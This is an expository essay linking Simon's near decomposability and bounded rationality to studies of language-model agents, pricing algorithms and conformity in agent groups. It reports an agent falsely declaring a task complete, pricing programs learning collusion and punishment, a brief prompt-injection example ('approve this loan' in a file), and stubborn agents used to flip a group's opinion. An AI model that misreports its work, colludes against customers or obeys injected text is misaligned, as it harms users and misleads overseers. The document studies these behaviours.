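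As a result, each room behaves almost as if the others did not exist over a short period, and over a long period the others affect it only through aggregates such as their average temperature. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) proved that a system whose blocks are linked weakly enough behaves like a set of independent subsystems combined with a simpler system that has one variable for each subsystem. Economists make a similar approximation when they study one market at a time and ignore its weak links with other markets, and the theorem gives a condition under which they may do so.

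A building with two rooms of two cubicles each is small enough to work out by hand. In this example, the hourly exchange rate is 1 between cubicles in the same room and 0.01 between each cubicle and the one across the wall in the other room.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

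If the labels also stand for temperatures, A1 changes by

(A2 − A1) + 0.01 × (B1 − A1)

degrees per hour. The other three cubicles follow the same pattern. The difference between two cubicles in a room shrinks from both ends, since the warm one cools while the cool one warms, so it fades at a rate of about 2 per hour. The difference between the average temperatures of the two rooms fades at a rate of 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 per hour. A difference that fades at rate *r* falls to about 37% of its original size in 1/*r* hours, its *time constant*. The time constant is therefore about half an hour within a room and 50 hours between rooms.

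Suppose the cubicles start at 28, 20, 18 and 14°C.

| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 28.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| 2 hours | 23.9 | 23.8 | 16.2 | 16.1 |
| 50 hours | 21.5 | 21.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| 200 hours | 20.1 | 20.1 | 19.9 | 19.9 |

After two hours, one thermometer per room is enough, because the two cubicles in each room are almost equally warm while the rooms are still more than seven degrees apart. How heat is divided between room B's cubicles hardly affects room A. If B1 and B2 had started at 14 and 18°C instead of 18 and 14°C, A1's temperature after two hours would differ by less than 0.002 degrees.

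If another thin partition replaces the wall between the rooms, the exchange rate across it rises from 0.01 to 1. The difference between the rooms then fades with a time constant of half an hour, as fast as the differences within them. The rooms no longer settle before the building as a whole does. The four cubicles now form a ring with equal links, so grouping A1 with B1 makes as much sense as grouping it with A2.

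Whether a real system is nearly decomposable depends on the relative strength of its links. In chemistry, it takes 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole to break a typical covalent bond, the kind that holds many molecules together, but only about 10 to break a hydrogen bond, which often joins one molecule to another. Because of this difference, a chemist can usually treat a molecule as a unit.

Simon thought that societies had a similar pattern because people have limited time and attention. A person can hold only one conversation at a time and cannot be a close friend to hundreds of people. Most members of an organisation deal regularly with only a few superiors, subordinates and colleagues, so departmental boundaries work much like the walls between rooms. The limits that keep people from being perfectly rational also help to divide the systems they live in. Simon found an exception in household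 spending, which has strong links to most industries at once, whereas the price of a product depends mainly on a few other products and on aggregates such as the general price level.

### When a part can be tested alone

Imagine that an engineer wants to predict the temperature of room A. She seals it off from room B, takes her readings, and finds that it settles at 24°C. If *c* is the exchange rate across the wall in the real building, her prediction for the room's average temperature after *t* hours will be too high by

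4 × (1 − e^(−2*ct*)) degrees,

where 4 is half the initial difference between the rooms. With the insulated wall, the error is 0.16 degrees after two hours and 2.5 degrees after 50. With the thin partition, it is already 3.9 degrees after two hours. Only the product of *c* and *t* matters, so she can tolerate a stronger link if she needs a prediction for a shorter time.

Studying a component alone therefore reliably predicts its behaviour in the whole system only where its links to the rest are weak, or slow compared with the period of interest. The engineer could also have been right by luck. If room B had started at the same average temperature as room A, she would have got the average right however thin the wall was. But she would have learned nothing about how room A behaves next to a colder room.

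She can do better without building the whole system. In the long run, room A responds mainly to the average temperature next door, so she can put a surface on the other side of the wall and keep it at 16°C, room B's starting average. After 50 hours her test room is at 20.9°C, much closer to the true 21.5°C than the sealed room's 24°C. But after 200 hours it has fallen to 17.1°C, while the real room A is at 20.1°C. A fixed substitute for the surroundings leaves out the component's effect on them. Here, heat coming through the wall warms the real room B, but her surface stays at 16°C.

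A researcher who gives a bank's loan officer forty files and watches her for an afternoon may predict the rest of her week quite well. But over a year, the sales team will notice which applicants she refuses and stop sending similar ones, so the mix of files she sees will change. Tests of a single AI agent may likewise stop predicting its behaviour once others adapt to it, which is one reason to run experiments on groups of AI agents too.

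Weak links are not always easy to identify, because a link can be weak in one way and strong in another. Egidi and Marengo distinguish three ways in which interactions can be more intense within a part than between parts: each element may depend more on the others, effects may spread faster, or more of the elements may interact. A bank's head office may write to the credit unit only once a year, but if it uses that letter to forbid loans to restaurants, it changes hundreds of decisions. A researcher who counted messages would rate this link among the bank's weakest.

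Even a link that is weak in every respect can eventually have a large effect if something in the system has a threshold. Suppose room B has a sprinkler that goes off at 19°C. If the room is sealed off, it settles at 16°C, so no test of the room alone would set off the sprinkler, however long the test lasted. In the building with the insulated wall, room B reaches 19°C after about 69 hours, and the sprinkler soaks everything in it. Ando and Simon's theorem does not cover the sprinkler, because it concerns systems in which effects are proportional to their causes, as heat flow is proportional to a difference in temperature.

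### Is the hierarchy in the system or in the description?

One criticism of Simon is that he may have found hierarchies everywhere, including in nature, because he had spent twenty years studying departments. Philip Agre made a historical argument of this sort in a 2003 paper, *Hierarchy and History in Simon's "Architecture of Complexity"*. As Foss summarises it, Agre held that Simon was writing against general systems theory, whose supporters placed self-organisation above any principle of hierarchy, and that Simon's argument strongly reflected its time. Large American companies with many divisions were then at the height of their prestige. Foss calls the spirit of that time "McNamaraism", after Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary known for managing by numbers.

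The history can explain why Simon noticed a pattern, but it cannot show whether the pattern exists. Covalent bonds are stronger than hydrogen bonds regardless of how people organise companies. Agre's argument is more convincing for societies, which have no agreed equivalent of bond energy, so researchers have to decide which interactions to count.

Simon himself raised a more general version of the doubt. We may understand the world because it is hierarchic, or it may look hierarchic because we cannot understand the rest of it. A system in which everything strongly affected everything else might be too complicated for anyone to describe, and so never appear in a list of examples. Simon's long list of hierarchies, from galaxies to symphonies, is therefore weak evidence of how common they are. He did not try to settle the question, though he thought the watchmakers gave some reason to believe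 that the world really is hierarchic, and allowed that this might not be the whole truth.

*A Critical Evaluation of the Concept of Hierarchy* adds that people can describe the same system in several ways, only some of which are hierarchical. The building with four cubicles can also be described in several ways, but some lead to better predictions than others. Someone who groups the cubicles by room, and ignores the heat passing through the wall between the rooms, predicts that A1 will be at 24.1°C after two hours. Someone who instead groups A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, and ignores the links between those pairs, predicts 27.8°C. The actual temperature is 23.9°C. An observer can choose either grouping, but the strengths of the links determine which one gives accurate predictions. When all four links are equally strong, neither grouping stays accurate for long, and an observer who still divided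 the building by room would be imposing that structure on it.

Simon suggested finding the groups in a society by recording who interacts with whom and how often, then looking for clusters, instead of relying on the official chart. Later researchers have tried to make such ideas precise for networks. According to *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025), a sign of near decomposability is that interactions at different levels differ by orders of magnitude and are stronger at lower levels. *On the Origins of Hierarchy in Complex Networks* (2013) measures hierarchy by how far a network departs from an ideal tree of relations. It also examines whether hierarchies arise because selection favours them or as a by-product of other constraints, a possibility that Simon's watchmaker parable leaves out. The two approaches measure different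 things, since a group of friends can form a tight cluster without any branching tree, and a chain of command can form a perfect tree even if its members mostly talk to people outside it.

Researchers have argued about whether human societies are nearly decomposable much more than they have measured it. Lane complains that Simon's 1973 essay on the subject explains why physical systems are nearly decomposable but not why social ones are, even though social systems were Simon's own field. The 1962 paper does give a reason, which is that people can deal with only a few others at a time. This makes weak links between departments plausible, but it doesn't establish how weak they are, and a few people who belong to several groups may connect those groups strongly.

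Some social bodies do not fit inside any one larger system. *Complex systems* (2011) gives the example of a business lobby that influences both government policy and the strategy of a healthcare company. A ministry can be mapped as part of the state, but placing the lobby inside either the state or the industry would leave out its influence on the other. A researcher could still draw a matrix of the lobby's links, but could not assume that every part belongs to exactly one larger system.

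The philosopher Paul Cilliers made this kind of overlap central to his criticism. In *Boundaries, hierarchies and networks in complex systems* (2001), he wrote that systems cannot do without hierarchies, but he objected to treating them as too clearly defined or too permanent, when in reality they cut across one another. In his introduction to a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity*, he praised the paper but called the assumption of near decomposability "a little optimistic". He argued that links that cross the hierarchy are nonlinear, meaning that their effects are not proportional to their causes, so those effects are hard to predict in general.

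The sprinkler shows that he had a point, since a link that carries little heat can still cause a flood. But parts joined by nonlinear links can sometimes still be studied separately. If the sprinkler went off at 30°C, the engineer could ignore it, because nothing in the building ever gets that warm. She would need to know where the thresholds are and whether the links can push a part across one. This is more work than measuring average flows, and in a society it may not be possible.

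Cilliers suggested calling complex systems decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time. The suggestion is hard to test as stated, but the building example gives it a definite meaning. The same two rooms can be treated separately when predicting their temperatures this afternoon, but not when predicting them next week. A claim that a system divides into parts is therefore incomplete without the behaviour it concerns, the period it covers and the size of error that is acceptable.

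A real system may also turn out not to be nearly decomposable. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that some of the mind's processes work as self-contained modules, an idea close to Simon's. Egidi and Marengo, who are sympathetic to Simon, report that psychologists have gathered strong evidence against Fodor's view and that he later became less definite about it. They say the idea of modules is perhaps more disputed in the study of the mind than in any other field. This is awkward for Simon's theory, because he spent much of his career on the psychology of thinking.

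A part can also behave differently inside a system because joining the system changes the part's own properties, which Lane notes happens in many systems with several levels. A cubicle's walls and the rates at which it exchanges heat stay the same when heat flows in and changes its temperature, but people change because they learn. An officer who has spent five years in the credit unit notices different things in a file than she did on her first day, so even an accurate test from that day may no longer predict what she will do, whether she works in the unit or alone.

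## AI agents as limited agents that learn

A developer can return a language-model agent to its original state, which nobody can do with a human loan officer. The model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, so an agent that restarts with empty notes is the same agent the developer tested. The agent changes as its notes fill up and when the developer trains the model further. How much its surroundings can shape it depends partly on its limits. Suppose the national bank gives the baker's loan application to such an agent.

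### The limits of a language-model agent

The agent reads the file through a *context window*, which limits how much text the model can take into account at once. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, the computer scientist Ian Foster compares the window to a person's working memory. The window can hold hundreds of pages, while a person can keep only a few things in mind. But an officer who has forgotten the details of the hotel contract may still remember that the bakery has a big new customer. Once the contract drops out of the agent's window, it has no influence on the decision unless the agent's notes or a tool bring it back.

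Models process text in *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and the bank pays for each one. An agent that has nearly used up its budget has to decide with what it has, much like a tired officer at the end of a long day, although the bank can choose the agent's budget and can't choose when the officer gets tired. Foster argues that this budget should depend on the goal. An operating system stops an ordinary program at a fixed limit, but an agent could reasonably spend more on a $60,000 loan than on a $600 one. The agent then has to use part of its budget to work out how much to spend, which brings back the regress that Conlisk described.

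The agent can read the file in seconds, but it may have to wait until Tuesday for the baker to answer a question. It can ask only if its tools allow it. When the form has no space for an oven, an officer can phone the baker, but an agent without a phone or email can't contact him, even if it has worked out exactly what it needs to know.

The agent's instructions supply decision premises, as the bank's manual does. People usually know the difference between an order from their boss and a sentence in a file, but an agent, as Foster points out, interprets both with the same mechanism. If the baker's accounts included the line "approve this loan", an officer would probably dismiss it, but an agent might obey. Its zone of acceptance would then include orders from people with no authority over it.

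The bank can run a thousand copies of an AI agent in one morning, which it cannot do with a human officer. It can also pass all of an agent's notes to its successor, so it need not lose knowledge when it replaces an agent. But the copies share the same blind spots, so one copy's approval of another's work is a poor second opinion. The agent has been trained on more text about law, accounting and baking than any officer could read in a lifetime, but it has no information about this particular bakery unless someone supplies it.

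People choose many of an AI agent's limits, so they can change its behaviour by adding one. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026) describes sessions in which language-model agents drew a picture together. Each agent controlled a square of 20 by 20 pixels and could see the whole picture, but none was given a goal. At first their patterns were elaborate and did not converge. Auber thinks simple shapes spread when people do the same exercise because nobody can hold a complicated picture in mind, whereas a model can describe as much as someone will pay for. After he limited the agents' descriptions, their patterns converged. The sessions were preliminary, and he also introduced some imitation of neighbours in the same phase, so the limit may not explain the whole change.

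### Do agents stop at "good enough"?

A person who satisfices has to recognise when an option is good enough, or when further search is hopeless, and then stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested recognising and stopping separately. Agents had eight actions to search and answer questions that required facts from two of ten paragraphs. In some runs the search tool had failed and returned unrelated paragraphs. After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, so that the question could not affect what the agent did next.

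The agents called a broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, but mostly kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right from knowledge it already had.

Changing the instructions mostly changed when the agents stopped, not what they responded to. Smaller models that were told about the eight-action budget tended to answer on the last action. When the budget doubled, they moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and did no better. A written rule to answer after five useless results had at most a partial effect. Changing the scaffolding to allow only an answer after five useless results worked for every model. This raised Claude Haiku's success rate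 from 50% to 60% over a mixture of working and failing tools.

This is good evidence that a system's structure can supply a stopping rule that its agents lack. The enforced rule may not always be best, since one small model succeeded more often with a stated budget. Models may also get better at deciding when to stop as they improve. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only one of the seven models that, without prompting, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence.

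Agents seem to find it harder to recognise a hopeless task than a useless result. *BAGEN* (2026) asked agents partway through a puzzle whether they could still solve it within budget. In runs that failed, they predicted success more than 70% of the time even after using 60% of the budget, and became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth.

Other agents stop too early. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents tried to turn their own abilities into reusable programs that take little compute. They ended 39 of 60 runs voluntarily, and one declared its task complete when it had only a partial file of 49 answers and nearly 4.95 million tokens left. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) kept the planning model, prompt and tools the same and varied the policy that determines whether an agent may finish. Under each policy, agents started from incomplete work on 22 tasks, three times each. They stopped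 without adequate support in 40 of the 66 runs under one policy, and in none of the 66 under another that required evidence of completion.

So an agent that stops early may not have judged its result good enough. Someone else may have set its threshold, or removed it. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) presents a search method that generally keeps exploring until its budget runs out, even after it finds a valid answer. A user can also state a threshold, but its effect depends on the wording. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to decline a question if their confidence was below a given percentage. Given a prompt that had worked for another model, one model almost never declined at thresholds below 80%. With 13 of 20 paraphrases of the prompt, that model declined more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

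A good threshold depends on how long the agent can search. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025) proves this for an agent that tries options until one meets its threshold, then keeps that option for the rest of its time. If rewards follow a bell curve and each trial is independent, the best threshold is about 0.7 standard deviations above average with ten steps, and about 1.6 with a hundred. If the threshold is too high, the agent may never stop searching. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a simple learning program with an explicit aspiration level never settles on an option when that level is too high. A bigger budget is a reason to be choosier only if more searching can find something better, which it could not for the agents that took sixteen actions instead of eight, because they were still using a broken tool.

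### Judging an agent by what it could know and compute

Programmers usually call a program correct if it produces the right output, regardless of the time and resources it needs. By this standard, Claude Haiku was wrong on nearly all of the 284 questions, but an agent that sensibly gave its best guess and guessed wrong would also be wrong. Foster proposes a standard based on bounded rationality, under which an agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given the information, time and resources it had.

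He connects this idea to *regret*, the gap

*V*\* − *V*(π)

between the value that the best possible policy would achieve with full information, *V*\*, and the value that the agent's own policy π achieves. On the 284 questions, an agent that could see the right paragraphs might score close to 100%. Claude Haiku could not see them, but it could have answered from memory and scored 40%. That leaves about 60 points of its regret to blame on the broken tool and about 40 on its failure to stop. Foster's alternative is a satisficing criterion, which asks whether the agent reached a set level given its resources. If the level were 35%, answering from memory would pass and continuing to search would fail.

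Like Simon's procedural rationality, the proposal does not specify what counts as reasonable. Copying an agent helps with this because researchers can restart it from the same point and see what another decision would have achieved, as Zhang and colleagues did. A bank cannot rerun an officer's decisions in this way. The standard must also cover what an agent could have found out within its budget. Otherwise, an agent that never opened the hotel contract could be excused for not knowing about it.

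Some results are unacceptable even when the decision behind them was reasonable. To prevent them, Foster recommends a *safety envelope*, a set of permitted states that the agent must never leave. It may be impossible to prove that a flexible agent will never choose a bad action, so he would use a smaller, trusted program to block such actions. If the bank wants a person to sign every loan above $100,000, its payment software can refuse to release the money without a signature, so the agent's reasoning doesn't have to be perfect on that point.

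### Training and use as two environments

The environment affects a language-model agent during training, when text, human ratings and rewards for completed tasks determine its weights, and again during use, through instructions, tools and the results of its actions. It can be hard to tell whether the training environment or the environment of use produced a given behaviour.

*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave shorter answers than users had asked for and left out whole sections, even though they could write at length. This is possibly because the people who rated answers during training preferred brief ones. If so, the models learned how much was enough from one group and applied it to others who wanted more. The study did not compare models with different training, so this explanation is untested.

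Simon treats memory as part of a person's environment. If a model's weights are a kind of memory, then nearly everything that distinguishes one model from another would belong to its environment. The agent would be little more than an arrangement of calculations and a procedure for learning, and retraining the model or rewriting its instructions would both count as changing its environment. Foster instead counts memory as part of the agent, and likens skills acquired in training to a person's memory for how to do things.

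The better boundary depends on the period we are studying. Over an afternoon, nothing the bank's customers do alters the weights, so we can treat the weights as the agent's own traits and compare them in two settings. Over a year, the developer may retrain the model on records of its work. Its weights then respond to its surroundings, just as the temperature of an insulated room eventually responds to the room next door. The boundary also depends on who is asking, because a bank that rents a model can change its instructions and tools but not its weights, while the developer can change all three. Only experiments can show whether values learned in training persist in a new setting.

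When several agents learn, each becomes part of the others' environment. If the bank's agent refuses every applicant with a recent loss, bakers may stop applying after a bad year. An agent that later learns from the bank's records will see few such applicants and have little chance to discover that some were good risks, even if no borrower or agent intended this result.

### An organisation that learns too fast

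The best-known model of such a loop is in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991), which simulated an organisation whose members learn from its official beliefs while those beliefs change in response to the members. March called the official beliefs the organisation's "code", meaning its rules, norms and procedures.

Reality in the model consists of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. Each of 50 members starts with a random belief of 1, −1 or 0 about each fact, where 0 means no opinion, and the code starts with no opinions at all. In every period, a member who disagrees with the code on some fact adopts the code's view with probability *p*₁, unless the code has no opinion. The code in turn learns from the members who are right about more facts than it is. If *k* is the number of those better-informed members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree,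 and *k* is positive, the code adopts their majority view with probability

1 − (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ.

With *p*₂ = 0.5 and a margin of three, that probability is 87.5%.

Members and the code eventually hold the same beliefs, some of which may be wrong. March found that these shared beliefs were more accurate when members learned slowly from the code, and most accurate when the code also learned quickly from them. To see why, suppose the code has adopted a wrong belief that about 17 members could correct. If members learn fast (*p*₁ = 0.9), each has only a 1% chance of still holding the right belief two periods later, so probably none do. If they learn slowly (*p*₁ = 0.1), about 14 still hold it, and the code has more time to learn from them.

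For any average learning speed, a mixture of fast and slow learners did better than members who all learned at the same speed. The slow learners contributed more of the new knowledge, but the fast ones gained more from it, so members had little reason to learn slowly. A moderate flow of new recruits also helped when members learned fast. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but what they knew was more often new to the organisation.

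March then let each fact change with a probability of 2% per period. Once everyone agreed, nobody could correct an outdated belief. A belief that was right when it froze has a

½ + ½ × 0.96ᵗ

chance of being right *t* periods later, which is 75% after 17 periods and about 56% after 50. In the simulation, the code's knowledge fell to the level of chance. When 10% of members left and new ones arrived in each period, it stayed at a moderate level. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends the model, found that experimenting also helps an organisation learn, as long as its members do not overdo it.

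The model assumes that the code can learn from better-informed members, although neither the code nor the members ever observe reality. Real organisations often struggle to identify the people who know more. The model is still a useful warning for anyone running many copies of an AI agent with shared notes. If all 50 members started with identical beliefs, the code would almost certainly copy those beliefs in the first period, including the wrong ones. It would be right about roughly a third of the facts and would never improve, whereas March's varied members reached at least 70%. Identical agents need some source of variety, such as different tools or cases, before they can learn from one another.

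### Programs that learned to keep prices high

All of March's members benefit if the code improves, but competing sellers who learn to keep prices high benefit at their customers' expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple programs would learn to do this by themselves. Two programs sold similar products and repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each chose from 15 prices and stored only the prices both had set in the previous round. They could not communicate, and they had no information about the market and no instruction to cooperate.

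The programs used *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that bring rewards. Each kept a table that rated every price in every situation. With 15 × 15 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 prices to choose from, the table had 3,375 entries. After each sale, the program updated one entry by the rule

new rating = (1 − α) × old rating + α × (current profit + δ × best rating in the next situation).

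Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profits. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, a rating of 5.0 would rise to 5.06 after a profit of 0.3 if the best rating in the next situation was 5.4. The programs chose prices at random at first, then relied more and more on their tables. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions at each combination of settings and usually stopped a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

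They measured the result by

Δ = (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the average profit, πᴺ the profit under competition and πᴹ the profit if the sellers acted as a single monopolist. The value is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. Depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented, it came out between 0.7 and 0.9.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether profits were high simply because the programs had missed a chance to undercut each other. They forced one program to cut its price once. The other responded by cutting its own price, and the two usually returned gradually to high prices over the next five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that was forced to cut its price earned less profit than it would have otherwise. So the programs had learned both to keep prices high and to punish undercutting.

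They could do this only because they remembered the last prices and valued future profits. Programs without memory cannot punish anyone, and they set prices close to competitive levels. When δ fell to 0.35, Δ dropped to 0.16, most of which could be due to the limited choice of prices. More competition also lowered Δ, but only to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. When a seller entered and left at random, Δ fell below 0.6.

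It is less clear how much this matters for real markets. With typical settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than a year and a half for sellers who change their prices every minute. Economists have also disputed whether such results depend on how the programs experiment. *Algorithmic Collusion*, by the same researchers (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues), reaffirms that programs which experiment at random do learn genuine collusion.

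### Language models as sellers

Language models remove much of the delay because they start with general knowledge about prices and competitors. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues on whether language models reach high prices without instructions to collude. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) report that such models can do this when products differ. The researchers then tested a harsher market with identical products, where the cheaper seller got every customer.

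Most ordinary learning programs ended up with prices near cost in this market, although two copies of one program kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the ceiling. The results for language models depended on their setup. Pairs of models kept prices high when each set a price every period and saw the full history, including its rival's prices. In another version, each model saw only a summary of its own results and, every 25 periods, chose how often to use each price. These pairs drove prices down almost to the lowest level available.

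Bichler and colleagues changed one part of the first version at a time, in a market with differing products. Prices stayed high when the models chose probabilities instead of a single price. They fell most when the rival's prices were hidden or a summary replaced the full history. The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain because there were only five runs for each change and they varied widely. But the models' notes fit the pattern. When the models saw full histories and the rival's prices, 96–99% of notes discussed the rival's likely response, compared with 3–6% when they saw summaries and no rival prices. An agent that cannot see its rival's price has trouble punishing a price cut, much like Calvano's programs without memory.

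The models also adapted quickly. In one run, a model faced a simple program that raised its price after a sale and lowered it after failing to sell. The model matched its rival's price from the third period on, and both reached the highest permitted price by period 21. The model did worse against a learning program that could calculate what every possible price would have earned. That program kept its price just below the model's and took 71% of the profit.

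A model with broad knowledge can still behave quite simply when it is given little information. Bichler and colleagues wrote a short rule that favours recently profitable prices, adjusts slowly and tries higher prices cautiously. The rule reproduced the final prices of the models given summaries more accurately than any alternative the researchers tested. Simon's ant is a fair comparison for these models, but a less convincing one for the models given their rivals' prices, because the rule did not explain how those models kept prices high.

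These results support the weak version of the structural claim, and give regulators a reason to examine what a pricing agent sees as well as its model and instructions. They also complicate the design version, because the sellers choose the design. The agents that saw summaries earned 71–72% of the profits against four ordinary learning programs over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting them. A seller facing such programs might therefore choose the design that gives customers low prices, while one facing another language model might prefer the design that keeps prices high. Differences between sellers may also help customers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts from a mathematical model that high prices are harder to sustain when one seller is less patient than another, because the less patient seller has more to gain from undercutting now.

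### "Machine behaviour" and Simon's science of the artificial

Nobody could have predicted these prices from the models' instructions alone. *Machine behaviour* (2019), by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, had made a broader case for observing such systems. It started from Simon's question of whether there could be a science of artificial things as well as natural ones. It proposed, "in line with Simon's vision", a field that would study intelligent machines as actors with their own patterns of behaviour and ecology, and not only as pieces of engineering. Nautilus' *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline* adds that researchers need to study these machines at several levels, just as physiology, psychology and sociology study people at different levels.

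In *Minds, Machines and Herbert Simon*, written two years later, Petter Holme doubts that this is quite what Simon meant. He argues that Rahwan and colleagues read "artificial" as in "artificial intelligence". Simon was writing about things that people make for a purpose and adapt to an environment, and Holme takes Simon's main lesson to be that we should study them as designed. Holme also distrusts analogies with biology. He says that calling the bots on a social network an "ecosystem" achieves little unless some result or method from ecology applies to them. But he allows that future societies of people and machines may be so lifelike that the distinction no longer matters.

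Later work has mostly followed Rahwan. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) explain an agent's behaviour by its traits, the constraints around it and the feedback it receives. They compare the model to the brain, which makes action possible but does not determine it.

In a pricing study, Calvano and colleagues forced a program to cut its price and watched how its rival reacted. They could also read the rival's table to see what it would do in all 225 situations. A language model has no such table, so Bichler and colleagues had to learn about its strategy by changing the design around it. They found that whether to show the model a competitor's prices was among the most important design choices.

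## What happens when many AI agents influence one another

Sellers watch each other's prices because those prices affect their profits. But agents can also influence one another when nothing is at stake and nobody has told them to agree. Suppose the national bank asks fifty copies of its loan agent whether to lend to bakers, and each copy sees the others' current answers before giving its own. A copy answers yes 69% of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 8% of the time when about 90% of them say no.

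A group that starts evenly split will very probably end up in favour of lending. But suppose a false report about bakers leads 45 copies to answer no. Each copy that answers again will probably repeat the majority's no, so the group may keep refusing bakers long after the bank has withdrawn the report, even though each copy on its own leans towards lending. This is *collective misalignment*, a group outcome that differs from what the members individually prefer or were trained to do.

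### Fifty agents and a list of opinions

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in nine language models in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. The researchers usually formed groups of 50 copies of one model and gave each copy one of two opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other agents' opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps and could not see its previous answer. The instructions did not ask for agreement or reward it. The experiments used 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political and a few harmless, such as pizza and pasta.

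They described the state of a group by

*m* = (*N*ₐ − *N*ᵦ)/*N*,

where *N*ₐ agents hold the first opinion, *N*ᵦ hold the second, and *N* is the size of the group. An even split gives *m* = 0, and a split of 5 to 45 gives *m* = −0.8.

In an experiment with Google's Gemma 3 27B, groups of 50 agents started from seven different splits between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", with 25 runs for each split. Groups that started evenly split always moved towards self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, some groups ended up on each side. When 45 did, virtually every group stayed with it.

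In other cases nothing went wrong. Groups of the same model always ended up supporting renewable energy, even when most agents started out supporting fossil fuels. Groups of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, moved towards supporting gender self-identification from every starting point. So the danger depends on both the model and the question.

### When a wrong majority lasts

For almost every model and pair of opinions, one rule described the probability that an agent would choose the first opinion:

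*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures the pull of the majority, and *h* measures the agent's own bias towards the first opinion. An agent with β = 0 answers at random. The copies in the bank example have β = 2 and *h* = 0.2.

Physicists use the same rule for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest. De Marzo and colleagues borrowed their method to work out when a wrong majority can last. Count the first opinion as +1 and the second as −1. An agent's average answer is then 2*P*(*m*) − 1, which equals tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]. The group stops moving, on average, when this matches the opinion it already has:

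*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)].

If *h* is positive, the agents lean towards the first opinion, and a lasting wrong majority is a stable solution with *m* below zero. Plotting both sides of the equation against *m* shows whether such a solution exists. The left side is a straight line with slope 1. The right side is an S-shaped curve with slope β(1 − *m*²) wherever it meets the line. If β is 1 or less, the line and curve meet only once, on the side the agents favour. If β is larger, they may meet three times, at a right majority, a wrong majority and a tipping point in between.

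A stronger bias shifts the curve until the wrong majority and the tipping point merge and disappear. At that moment the curve just touches the line, so their slopes are equal:

β(1 − *m*²) = 1, which gives *m* = −√(1 − 1/β).

Putting this value back into the equation gives the critical bias:

*h*꜀ = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh reverses tanh. For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so the critical bias is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27.

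The copies of the bank's agent have a bias of 0.2 towards yes, which is too weak to prevent a lasting wrong majority. Once more than about 36 of the 50 copies say no, the group tends to settle at about 94% noes. If their bias were 0.3, the group would eventually return to yes from any starting point. The table shows how strongly agents can favour an opinion and still get stuck with the opposite one.

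| Pull of the majority (β) | Critical bias | How often an agent with that bias picks its favoured opinion in an evenly split group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |

The equation describes averages. In a real group, a lucky run of answers may eventually break up a wrong majority, but this can take a very long time.

By this measure, more than 60% of the opinion pairs were at risk for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B had fewer pairs at risk because the majority influenced them less. The researchers tested the boundary on 20 random pairs for each model, starting groups with 95% of agents on the wrong side. The boundary correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed on the wrong side from those on which they recovered.

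An outsider could also push a group past its tipping point. The researchers added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their answer, to 50 ordinary agents discussing gender and sex. The ordinary agents changed sides and did not change back when the stubborn ones left. On renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents shifted the group only while they were present. For some pairs, fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough. According to the same theory, about 20 stubborn agents answering no would be enough to turn the fifty copies at the bank against bakers.

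### Is the wrong majority really wrong?

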